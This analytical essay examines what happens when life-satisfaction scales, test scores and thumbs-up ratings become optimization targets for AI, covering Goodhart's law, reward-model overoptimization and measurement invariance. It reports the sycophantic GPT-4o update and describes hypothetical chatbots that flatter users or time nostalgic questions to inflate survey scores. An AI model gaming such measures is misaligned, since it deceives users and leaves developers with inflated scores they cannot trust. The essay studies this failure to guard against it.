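# Wellbeing and learning measures turned into optimization targets for AI

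## The instruments and how AI systems come to optimize them

We can't directly observe how satisfied people are with life or how much algebra they know, so psychologists and teachers give them standard questions or tasks and turn the answers into a score. Companies do much the same when they ask customers whether a service was good. Designers created these instruments to describe people, for example by comparing groups or following a trend.

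AI developers have begun to train models to raise wellbeing and learning scores, and to use those scores to choose between versions of a product. A provider may also earn more when the scores improve. A score used in any of these ways is an *optimization target*. Whatever raises it is the *optimizer*, which may be a training algorithm, a product team or a paid provider. It is unclear how well a score used as a target still measures the wellbeing or learning of the people who answered the questions.

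### Three instruments

The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985, consists of five statements. Three are about whether the person's life is currently close to their ideal, whether its conditions are excellent, and whether they are satisfied with it. The other two are about the past, and the last one, in the wording that the University of California, San Diego reprints, is "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing." Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals run from 5 to 35. UNC's *Satisfaction with Life Scale (SWLS)* lists 20 as neutral, 21 to 25 as slightly satisfied, and 26 to 30 as satisfied. Someone who slightly agrees with all five statements scores 25, and raising one rating by one point would put them in the next band.

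Pavot (2018) reports in *The Cornerstone of Research on Subjective Well-Being* that researchers have used the Satisfaction With Life Scale in thousands of studies and translated it into more than 30 languages. The scale takes about a minute to complete, and researchers and practitioners may use it free of charge under the terms on Diener's University of Illinois page, *Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)*. Any AI developer can therefore obtain all five items, and the training data of large language models almost certainly includes them.

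A school test usually stands for much more than it contains. Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, imagines a magazine publisher who wants interns with strong vocabularies. The applicants know far too many words to test them all, so the publisher picks 40, leaving out words that everyone knows and words that nobody knows, since neither would separate one applicant from another. An eighth-grade mathematics test has the same structure. Its designers decide what counts as eighth-grade mathematics and how much weight algebra gets against plane geometry, then write items that sample from that map. (A quiz on this week's vocabulary list is an exception. Those words are all the teacher wants to know about, so drilling them does no harm.)

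Satisfaction questions can be even shorter. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for rating its replies, which form a one-question survey with two possible answers and no written question. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because the reply may have been correct or it may have been what the user hoped to hear.

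### Reliability, validity and invariance

An instrument's *construct* is the attribute its designers want it to measure, such as life satisfaction for Diener's scale or vocabulary for the publisher's test. Each question or task is an *item*.

Researchers, including Swami, Stieger and colleagues (2025) in *Life satisfaction around the world*, define life satisfaction as a person's judgement of their own life by their own criteria. Unlike a pupil's knowledge of a word, life satisfaction therefore consists of the person's own judgement. If a chatbot persuades someone to judge the same life by easier criteria, their life satisfaction has arguably risen under this definition. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI companies to offer a mode optimized for long-term wellbeing, which they understand more broadly to include how people function and how their lives turn out. On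 that view, the person may well be no better off. So there is a gap between the life satisfaction scale and the goal of long-term wellbeing even before an AI system is optimized.

*Reliability* is the share of the differences between people's scores that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. Koretz's publisher might have tested *parsimonious* in place of *feckless*. If the two words are equally hard, the average over many applicants stays put, but some applicants know one and not the other, and the ranking shifts a little. In the usual notation a score X is the sum of a part T that would recur and an error E that would not, with the two unrelated, and

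reliability = Var(T) / Var(X),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. A reliability of 0.8 means that four fifths of the variance in scores would recur.

Researchers often estimate reliability by giving people the same scale again later. They can also measure how consistently people answer the different items on one scale, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. Pavot gives 0.7 to 0.75 as the usual minimum for alpha, and cites a meta-analysis in which retest correlations for wellbeing were about 0.70 over one year and 0.50 over five. Some of that decline must be real change in people's lives. Alpha can't be calculated for a thumbs button, because it has only one item.

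T is whatever part of a score recurs across repeated measurements, and it need not be the construct the instrument is meant to measure. Koretz compares this to a weighing scale that always reads too high, and Pavot calls it being "reliably wrong".

*Validity* is how far the evidence supports what somebody concludes from a score. Koretz insists that it belongs to the conclusion rather than the test. A good final exam in statistics, for example, supports conclusions about basic statistics but very few about mathematics in general. In Koretz's variation on the story of the interns, someone gets hold of the 40 words and teaches their meanings to every applicant on the way in. The words are as good a sample as before, and the applicants do now know them, but the publisher can no longer infer anything about the rest of the applicants' vocabulary. This is *score inflation*, a rise in scores larger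 than the rise in the construct.

Wellbeing researchers have no larger word list to check a scale against, so they check whether its scores agree with other wellbeing scales and with reports from people who know the respondent well, such as a spouse or roommate, and whether they correlate negatively with measures of depression or anxiety. Pavot cites several studies in which self-reports and reports from acquaintances agreed.

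*Measurement invariance* means that people with the same level of the construct get the same expected score, regardless of which group they belong to or when they are measured. It can fail even when everyone answers honestly. Swami and colleagues describe research in which German respondents, thinking about life satisfaction, focused on basic needs such as a place to live, while Chinese respondents mentioned good living conditions such as a high income. A German and a Chinese respondent who are equally satisfied might therefore give different answers.

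Statisticians test for invariance in steps, asking whether the items group together in the same way in each group (configural invariance), then whether each item relates equally closely to the construct (metric), then whether people at the same level of the construct give the same average answer to each item (scalar). Most researchers want scalar invariance for at least some items before they compare averages. Earlier work on the Satisfaction With Life Scale often fell short of this. In one review, 10 of 11 cross-national studies got no further than the configural or metric step. Swami and colleagues studied 56,968 respondents in 65 nations and concluded that the scale largely measures one common construct across nations, languages, genders and age groups. Joshanloo (2022), in *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences*, found full scalar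 invariance between groups in a Dutch sample of 5,369. Neither study compared people before and after an AI system had optimized their answers, which is the comparison needed for an optimized score.

### Four routes from score to target

A score can serve as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, the developer uses reward signals to rate them, and the training algorithm makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. The rating often comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate a reply. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals for an update of GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT.

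A company can also use a score to choose between product versions. OpenAI tried the same update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions in live use. It launched the update because those users seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that something was off.

Personalization works one user at a time. A chatbot with memory can come to give each user the kind of answer that user rewards, such as reassurance or bluntness. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

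Finally, a payer can tie money to the score. In Texarkana around 1970, contractors used teaching machines to teach disadvantaged children for a fee that depended on each pupil's test gains. They turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. A mental-health provider has a similar incentive if its fee depends on patients' scores on common questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 for depression or the GAD-7 for anxiety.

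These routes differ in how strongly they optimize a measure. An A/B test picks among the few versions a team has built, whereas a training run adjusts the model repeatedly. The routes can also combine. OpenAI used thumbs data to help train the GPT-4o update and then to help evaluate it, so a fault in the data could affect both steps. It withdrew the update within days because the model's responses were too agreeable.

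### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the step from evaluating to steering

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, warned that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Suppose that sales of wedding rings predict births. If a government restricts ring sales to reduce births, couples will marry without rings and have children whether or not they marry, so ring sales will no longer predict births, even though nobody has cheated.

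The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. He was thinking of people with a stake in the indicator. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes this claim, known as Campbell's law, beside Goodhart's. American police departments of the 1960s illustrate both effects. Under pressure to show that they solved a large share of crimes, some did not record a complaint until they had solved it, which inflated the reported share. The pressure also distorted sentencing, because a burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some that the burglar had not committed.

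*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, repeats the popular version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is a stronger claim than Goodhart or Campbell made. Both described tendencies, and a score under light pressure may stay informative for years. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. They say the problem grows with the optimization power applied to the proxy, and therefore think it is especially critical for AI.

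A score puts optimization pressure on an AI system only when someone uses it to change the system or choose between versions. A researcher who gives Diener's scale to the users of two chatbots and publishes the averages is evaluating the chatbots, while a company that changes its chatbot to raise the average is steering it. Evaluation easily becomes steering. A team that runs a wellbeing evaluation on twenty candidate versions and ships the one that scores highest has steered by the score, even if no training run used it.

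Anderson and colleagues propose using opt-in surveys, days or weeks after a conversation, first for evaluation and then, where researchers have validated them, as training signals. They name the Satisfaction With Life Scale only for evaluation, at the level of whole studies. The weak point is validation, which can show that a score tracks wellbeing while nobody is optimizing for it, but not that it will keep doing so once somebody does, which is the problem Goodhart warned about. In response to the objection that such surveys are noisy and biased, they argue that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which also shape people's lives and which nobody audits. That is a fair reason to prefer a wellbeing score to time spent in the app as a target, but it doesn't justify taking the score at face value afterwards.

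### What is different about an AI optimizer

Teachers coached pupils for tests long before AI. But a teacher can try only a handful of approaches in a school year, while a training run compares a vast number of replies and reinforces whatever scores well. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology, which is about tests of AI models, stresses that this can happen without anyone understanding the test, devising a way around it and carrying that out. It adds that people often disregard even obvious ways to do better on a measure, and that a model won't. Texarkana suggests that people exploit measures somewhat more readily than the essay implies. Still, a teacher knows what the test is for and can refuse to drill it, while a training algorithm uses only the score.

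A chatbot that adjusts to each user until that user's answer goes up undoes one of the standard safeguards of survey research. Pavot notes that passing moods matter little in very large surveys, because one respondent's bad day cancels another's good one. If the errors are random and independent, the error in the average of n responses shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But the chatbot pushes all the errors in the same direction, so they don't cancel. If it adds half a point to everyone's score, the average is half a point too high, regardless of the number of respondents.

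Survey researchers know that some things can change an answer without changing the construct being measured, such as the respondent's mood, the preceding questions, or a wish to seem happy in front of the interviewer. They have defences against these, for example shuffling the order of the questions. Training can also exploit influences that nobody has identified, because the algorithm reinforces any turn of phrase that goes with higher answers. The GPT-4o update was a milder case, since OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy (unwarranted agreement and flattery) for a while. But no evaluation before the launch specifically tracked it, and each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself.

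How far all this applies to a slow instrument like the Satisfaction With Life Scale depends on how closely feedback can be tied to particular replies. A thumbs-up can arrive seconds after the reply it rates, but a life-satisfaction score may arrive weeks later, after hundreds of replies, and nobody can tell which of them affected it. Anderson and colleagues treat this as a credit-assignment problem, and for now it makes such scales awkward to train on directly. One remedy they suggest is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation and use its predictions as a denser reward. Such a model could make a life-satisfaction score nearly as easy to optimize as a thumbs-up.

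## What optimization does to a score

The recurring part of a score, T in the reliability formula, is usually a mixture, so it helps to split it in two and write the score as

X = C + B + E,

where C is the construct, B is the sum of all stable influences that have nothing to do with the construct, and E is random error. On a vocabulary test, B might include skill at guessing between multiple-choice options. On a satisfaction survey it might include a habit of agreeing with any statement on the page. A pupil who guesses well this week will guess well next week too, so B raises reliability just as C does.

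### Choosing the best of 100 versions

Suppose a company builds 100 versions of a chatbot, gives each one to a different group of users for a month, and then has the chatbot present the five statements of the Satisfaction With Life Scale. A version's score is its users' average, rescaled so that scores across versions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Of the variance in scores, 60% comes from the construct, meaning real differences in how satisfied with life the versions leave their users. Another 20% comes from stable irrelevant influences, such as a warm manner that makes people answer more generously. The last 20% is random error, such as which users landed in which group. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the three parts are independent and normally distributed.

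The company picks the version with the highest score. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.5. Each part of the score contributes in proportion to its share of the variance, so about 1.5 of the winner's score comes from the construct, 0.5 from things like a warm manner, and 0.5 from luck.

A careful team now tests the winner again on new users. The warm manner carries over but the luck doesn't, so the score comes out at about 2.0, four fifths of the original gain. Only 1.5 of that is the construct, but the team can't tell this from the retest. With luck's share still at 0.2, the result would also have been 2.0 if the remaining 0.8 had been all construct or all manner. In the first case the whole 2.0 would have been real, and in the second the users would have been no more satisfied than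 before. A successful retest is therefore good evidence that the gain wasn't luck, but not that it is in the construct.

Larger groups of users don't solve this either. With enough users per version, the random error disappears, but the winner's construct value rises only from 1.5 to about 1.7, because the company is still choosing partly for warm manner. Choosing on the construct directly, if that were possible, would give about 1.9. The 1.5 obtained with the flawed score is more than three quarters of that, so the selection was worth making, but it would be a mistake to report its result as 2.5 or 2.0.

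### From choosing to acting

In that example, the versions existed before anyone looked at the scores. A teacher or a training algorithm, however, changes performance and may raise B without changing C. The 60% share describes differences among unoptimized versions, so it may not hold for a deliberate gain.

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, worked out a way to think about such gains on school tests. They treat a test as a collection of *performance elements*, a deliberately vague term for everything that affects either the score or the conclusion people draw from it. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, restate the definitions. If the score ζ is any function of the performance elements π₁, π₂ and so on, the *effective test weight* of element i is

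λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ,

the rate at which the score changes when performance on that element changes and everything else stays put. Each element also has an *inference weight*, which is its importance to the conclusion. Inference weights are usually vague, since hardly anyone writes down how much each bit of algebra matters to "knowing algebra".

ASCD's *Teaching to the Test* describes a vocabulary test with 25 items from a list of 500 words. A pupil who knows 300 of the 500 should get about 15 of the 25 right, or 60% of each. If a tutor then teaches the pupil the 10 tested words they didn't know, the score rises to 100%, but knowledge of the list rises only to 62%. Each tested word has an effective test weight of 4 percentage points and each untested word has zero, while all 500 words have the same inference weight of 0.2 points.

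The framework sorts elements by comparing the two weights. *Tested elements* matter to the conclusion and appear in the test, though often in the wrong proportion. On one test that Koretz or Béguin examined, coordinate geometry counted for far more than the state's standards justified, because the item writers kept using it in algebra questions. *Implicit elements* matter to the conclusion but don't appear in the test. Even a test that covers every topic in the curriculum leaves out a great many of them, because any topic can take many forms and a test has room for only a few. Other elements affect the score but are irrelevant to the conclusion. For example, if a test writer always draws lines that slope upwards and cross the vertical axis above zero, familiarity with that kind of graph earns students points.

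A test's omissions do little harm when nothing depends on the score. Pupils who are good at the tested material are mostly good at the rest, so a well-chosen sample of elements can represent the whole. When there is pressure to raise scores, performance on the tested elements can improve while performance on the rest stays the same. Koretz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of preparation, aside from cheating, that can cause this.

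*Reallocation* moves teaching time towards topics that count heavily on the test. Pupils get better at those topics, and their results on each may be accurate, but the total score is misleading because people read it as covering the neglected topics too. *Coaching* concentrates on details of the test that don't matter to the conclusion people draw from the score. One preparation book for a Massachusetts test pointed out that questions on the Pythagorean theorem generally have whole-number answers, and advised tenth-graders to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil can follow that advice without being able to work out the sides of any other right triangle, so even the result for that one topic is too high.

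Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that aligning a test with the curriculum is not enough to prevent score inflation. Even if every item is worth teaching, scores will become inflated if teachers make room for those items by dropping other material that the conclusions drawn from the scores depend on. In an interview with Education Week (2008), Koretz added that this kind of preparation requires the test's content, format, style or scoring to be at least partly predictable, and it usually is.

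The same distinction applies to chatbots. Suppose a company wants to improve long-term wellbeing and trains a companion chatbot on Diener's five statements. The chatbot might spend its conversations on how users judge their lives and stop asking whether they are sleeping or seeing friends, which would be reallocation. It would be coaching if the chatbot started asking a nostalgic question just before the survey because that raises agreement with the statement about living one's life over.

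### Where the effort goes

An optimizer with limited resources will also consider how much time or effort each element takes to improve. In an invented example, a tutor, human or AI, has ten hours to prepare a pupil for an algebra test. The tutor can spend each hour on the types of equation on the test, on word problems that the test leaves out, or on the test's format, which the pupil can master in three hours.

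| Use of an hour | Gain in that skill | Weight in the score | Score points per hour | Weight in knowledge of algebra | Knowledge points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested equation types | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Untested word problems | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Test format | 6 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

A tutor who splits the time evenly between equations and word problems raises the score by 7 points and knowledge by 10. A tutor who wants the highest score starts with the format, because it adds the most points per hour, and turns to equations once further work on the format adds no points. Three hours of format and seven of equations raise the score by 15.2 points, more than twice as much as the even split, but raise knowledge by only 5.6, a little over half as much.

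The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in a 1991 paper on workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. Stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others if the tasks compete for the worker's time. An employer may therefore do better with weak incentives, or with a fixed wage, even for output that is easy to measure. One of their examples was teachers whose pay depends on test scores. The problem is less severe when the tasks help each other, and practising equations probably makes a pupil somewhat better at word problems. A fixed wage relies on people doing some good work that nobody specifically pays for, and a training algorithm has no equivalent of that effort for elements outside the reward.

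Maximizing an incomplete measure can leave total value higher or lower than before. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and the proxy (the measure that stands in for the real goal) omits some of the things that matter. In this model, maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. In Neth's example, total value is x + y, for instance happiness plus beauty, and the proxy counts only x. The resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither x nor y can go below zero. Maximizing the proxy raises x to about 4.25 and reduces y to zero. Total value therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 for someone who started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 for someone who started with 2 of each. The damage depends on how good things were to begin with and on how far the neglected feature can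 fall. For example, a school that had taught word problems well would lose more by neglecting them than one that had hardly taught them.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Tutors, surveys and chatbots can break the link between score and construct through different mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant name the four main ones. The best-of-100 example was a case of *regressional* Goodhart. Selecting for a high score also selects for a high error, so the winner's construct value predictably falls short of its score. This happens with any measure that isn't exact.

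*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a score beyond the range in which people have observed how it relates to the construct. Researchers have plenty of experience to suggest what it means when a person's total on Diener's scale rises from 18 to 24. A total of 35 requires strong agreement with all five statements, including the one about changing almost nothing. Ordinary samples contain few people with that total, and some of them may have ticked the top box throughout. A chatbot that moved most of its users to 35 would produce scores that validation studies had barely covered.

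In the *causal* variant, someone changes what a score depends on by intervening on one of its causes. For example, satisfied people tend to give higher ratings partly because they tend to be in a better mood. If a chatbot tells a good joke just before the survey, mood depends largely on the joke, and the rating goes up without any increase in satisfaction. In Manheim and Garrabrant's school example, two tests correlate partly because scores on both depend on general test-taking skill. If a teacher trains that skill in everyone, it no longer links the scores, and the correlation between them probably drops.

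*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. The Texarkana contractors are a clear case, and they fit a subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a story in which the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A developer with an honest survey and no contractors avoids this variant but can still face regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart.

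### When more optimization helps, stalls or does harm

In the best-of-100 example, testing more versions always helped. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) note that the maximum of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n), slowly but without limit. With 10,000 versions, the winner would score about 3.9, of which 2.3 would come from the construct. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that the construct still contributes a fixed share of the winning score under extreme selection when construct and error are normal, even if correlated, as long as the construct varies more than the error.

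The score does get worse at ranking the top versions. Its correlation with the construct is 0.77 across all versions in the example but only about 0.36 within the top 1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it *benign* Goodhart when the correlation weakens but the goal keeps improving.

Much here depends on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. A normal error exceeds five standard deviations about once in 3.5 million draws. An error from a heavier-tailed distribution with the same standard deviation (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) does so about once in 600. Histograms of a few hundred errors from each distribution could look much alike.

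To see why rare errors matter so much, suppose a version scores 10 and its construct value is either 0 or 1, each equally likely before we see the score. The error must then be 10 if the value is 0, or 9 if it is 1.

- If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the construct value is almost certainly 1.
- If errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by the same factor with every unit (a factor of 2.7, say), the odds are 2.7 to 1.
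- If the density falls as 1/x⁴, as it does far out in the heavy-tailed distribution above, the odds are only 1.5 to 1.

At a score of 100, the odds are even more decisive in the normal case and still 2.7 to 1 in the Laplace case, but they have dropped to 1.04 to 1 in the heavy-tailed case. There, the score provides almost no evidence, even though it is ten times as high.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Whether or Where?* for a construct with an upper limit and an optimizer that keeps the highest-scoring of N candidates. As N grows, the winner's construct value approaches the maximum if the score's errors are normally distributed, and levels off above the pool's average if they follow a Laplace distribution. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the pool's average, so a huge search does no better than picking at random. If a moderate search did better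 than random, searching past the peak lowered the construct value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law *weak* when further optimization is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. Their rough rule for power-law errors, which are heavy-tailed, is that with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting more narrowly than the top half of candidates can already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of about 0.99995. Under normal errors, the best-of-100 selection worked well with a correlation of 0.77. A validity coefficient is therefore not enough to determine how far a measure can safely be optimized.

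*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a more hopeful result *Goldilocks' law*. No matter how little information about the true goal a developer can supply, some proxy improves on the status quo if the optimizer's capabilities are limited enough.

### Errors that depend on the construct

So far the error has mostly been independent of the construct. When it isn't, even normal errors can ruin the result. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a small counterexample. The construct is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates more than one standard deviation from the mean have no error, while the rest have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of the construct, so the measure is unbiased in the usual sense. Yet among the very highest scores, the average construct value goes to zero, because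 an ordinary candidate with a large positive error is more likely to reach an extreme score than an exceptional candidate is.

If the errors vary most where the construct is lowest, selecting on the score can give a worse outcome than picking at random. Gui and colleagues prove this for normal errors and also found it in simulations, including one in which the score failed under heavy selection despite a rank accuracy of 0.83. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but the heaviest tail at the worst levels. The goal then falls without limit as the measure rises. A lighter tail isn't necessarily better, because in the dependent case that Majka and El-Mhamdi study, the goal collapses faster when the tail is lighter (though still heavy).

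Yano and colleagues describe the competition between good and bad candidates for AI answers that are either correct or incorrect. Their formula can be tried on chatbot versions. Suppose that versions which help their users score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and versions which merely flatter score 0 on average but vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.3. In a small search a helpful version usually wins. In a large one the best flatterer overtakes, at a number of candidates near

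n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)],

which comes to roughly 260. If the flatterers' standard deviation is 1.2 instead, n* is roughly 270,000. The formula is only a first approximation, but the sensitivity is real. A difference in spread that few studies could detect decides whether the trouble starts after hundreds of candidates or hundreds of thousands.

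Heavy-tailed gaps can also come from the optimizer's effect on people. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it has shown them. The measure used to choose among recommenders understated this habit-forming effect. Across 100,000 randomly drawn settings, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the setting with the highest measured score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the true goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539. They say this toy model isn't compelling evidence about practice, but a chatbot that shapes how its users judge their lives has a similar feedback loop.

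### What the theorems leave open

Most of these theorems describe what happens in the limit, but real optimization is finite. Gui and colleagues show that a search over N candidates depends almost entirely on the top 1/N of the score distribution. With 64 candidates, about half of all winners come from above the 99th percentile. A fault confined to the top 0.1% has almost no visible effect until the search includes roughly a thousand candidates. In one of their simulations, the errors had a tail just heavy enough to guarantee that results would eventually decline, but results were still improving at 512 candidates, the largest number they tried. Results that improve as a search grows may therefore still get worse in a larger search.

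Most of the results also concern selection from a fixed pool, whereas training creates new behaviour. Kwa and colleagues come closer to training by studying a model that is rewarded for its score but penalized for drifting from its original behaviour, a common safeguard. If the score's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some models earn enormous rewards while hardly drifting and are no better than the original. When Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two open reward models, the tails looked mostly light. But other researchers have measured declines under heavy optimization against reward models, so the team suspects that the errors depend on true value.

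Wellbeing scales and school tests don't fit the assumptions well. Diener's scale stops at 35, and a score with a maximum can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, so the most dramatic heavy-tail results don't apply to it directly. But the maximum also means that the error can't be independent of the true level. Someone whose true level is 33 can gain at most 2 points from error, while someone at 15 can gain 20. The heavy-tail results may still apply to a reward model that predicts the scale, because its outputs often have no maximum.

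The biggest gap is that nobody knows the tail of a real instrument's error distribution, since that would require knowing the construct it measures. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that the breaking point can't be located in advance and that the harmful regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The first conclusion looks right for wellbeing scales, but an unknown tail isn't evidence of a heavy one, and the second conclusion goes beyond the theorems, which cover particular families of distributions.

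When a task has checkable answers, researchers can test whether the answers a reward model scores highest are actually good. Gui and colleagues did this for 13 reward models on five tasks. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all involving the same programming task, the highest-scoring answers were worse than average. A similar check on a life-satisfaction score would need an independent measure of satisfaction that stays accurate for the people with the highest scores.

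## Which measurement properties fail and which keep looking sound

Without such a measure, a developer who wants to know whether an optimized score still means anything will probably look at the statistics researchers normally report for a scale, such as reliability and correlations with other measures. Optimizing the score makes some of these statistics worse, leaves others unchanged, and improves a few.

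### A model of a single item

To see why, it helps to look at the items separately. Statisticians usually model a person's answer to item j as

xⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼC + εⱼ.

C is the person's level of the construct, measured from a reference point such as the average of an earlier sample. The *intercept* τⱼ is the expected answer from somebody at that reference point. The *loading* λⱼ is how much the expected answer rises when C rises by one unit, and εⱼ is error that averages zero. Two statements can have the same loading and different intercepts if one is harder to agree with.

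Stable irrelevant influences (the B in X = C + B + E) have no term of their own here. If they affect everyone equally, they end up in the intercept. Those that affect some people more than others add variance that the items share, which an analyst who assumes a single construct will tend to attribute to C.

Suppose the average level of the construct changes from μ to μ′ while an item's intercept changes from τⱼ to τ′ⱼ and its loading stays put. The average answer then changes by

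(τ′ⱼ − τⱼ) + λⱼ(μ′ − μ).

Only the second term is a change in the construct. Anyone who reads a higher average as an improvement assumes the first term is zero.

The levels of measurement invariance are restrictions on this model. Configural invariance requires only that the same items load on the same constructs in each group. Metric (*weak*) invariance also requires equal loadings across groups, so that researchers can compare how strongly the construct is related to other things in each group. Scalar (*strong*) invariance adds equal intercepts, which make averages comparable. *Strict* invariance adds equal error variances, so that each item is equally noisy in each group.

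### Two items rise by one point

Suppose a chatbot's users rate Diener's five statements at 4.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 for each statement and a correlation of 0.5 between any two. The total averages 24 and has a standard deviation of about 4.6. The formula for Cronbach's alpha on a scale of k items is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total),

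which gives 5/4 × (1 − 7.2/21.6), or 0.83.

Now a new version of the chatbot gets every user to rate two of the statements one point higher (assuming nobody had already given either a 7), although nobody has become more satisfied with life. The average total rises from 24 to 26, which moves the average user from "slightly satisfied" to "satisfied". Many product teams would welcome this gain of 0.43 standard deviations.

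Alpha is still 0.83, because adding one point to everybody's rating doesn't change any variance. It also doesn't change the correlations between the statements, or the total's correlations with last month's total, a depression questionnaire and a spouse's report. Factor analysis, which is used to find the constructs behind a set of items, relies on the same variances and correlations, so a single construct fits the five statements exactly as well as before.

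Two of the model's intercepts have changed, and no other parameters have. With enough respondents, a test of scalar invariance between the old and new versions would detect this. The analyst could then compare the users on the three unaffected statements, and would find no change in life satisfaction.

### Evidence from job applicants

Job applicants have a reason to raise their scores on personality questionnaires, and psychologists have studied the effect on the scores for decades. This research is the closest large body of evidence on self-report scales under pressure, although the applicants are raising their own scores on purpose. Most of the questionnaires measure the Big Five traits of conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion, agreeableness and openness.

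In 1999, Viswesvaran and Ones pooled experiments in which participants were told to make a good impression. According to Boss, Koenig and Melchers, in the experiments that tested the same people with and without this instruction, conscientiousness scores were nearly one standard deviation higher with it. This estimates how far people can shift their answers when they try.

Real applicants shift their scores less. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland et al., 2006) combined 33 studies and found that applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than non-applicants on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 on extraversion. Part of each gap might be real, because the applicants and non-applicants were different people. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly,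 2021) avoided this problem by pooling 20 studies in which the same people answered once as applicants and once with little at stake. They still scored moderately higher as applicants. *Disentangling Substantive Traits and Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (Seitz, 2026) puts that difference at half a standard deviation or more. On the life-satisfaction scale in the example, half a standard deviation would be 2.3 points, slightly more than the false gain from two items.

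### Retest reliability

Retest correlations don't change if everyone's score goes up by the same amount, but applicants' scores go up by different amounts. Seitz cites an estimate that 56% of applicants exaggerate their good qualities and 17% make outright false claims. So the correlation between people's scores as applicants and their scores in low-stakes conditions is typically lower than an ordinary retest correlation.

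A retest after the optimization wouldn't necessarily show that a scale had become a worse measure of its construct. Suppose the construct contributes 60 units of variance, stable irrelevant influences 20 and random error 20, so that reliability is 0.80. A chatbot with memory then consistently inflates some users' answers more than others', which adds 20 units of stable variance. Reliability rises to 100/120, or 0.83, while the construct's share of the variance falls from 60% to 50%. A team that tested its users twice, a few weeks apart, would conclude that the scale had become slightly more reliable.

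The damage would show up in the correlation between scores from before and after the chatbot began doing this. If the new bias is unrelated to everything else, that correlation is 80/√(100 × 120), or 0.73, instead of the expected 0.80. But real changes in people's lives also lower a retest correlation, so the team would need a comparison group using an unoptimized version over the same period.

### Internal consistency

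Alpha can rise or fall. It rises when an irrelevant influence affects all the items and affects some people more than others. Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026) note in *Faking in high stakes personality assessments* that faking inflates the correlations between items for this reason. If the correlations between the five statements rose from 0.5 to 0.6, alpha would rise from 0.83 to 0.88.

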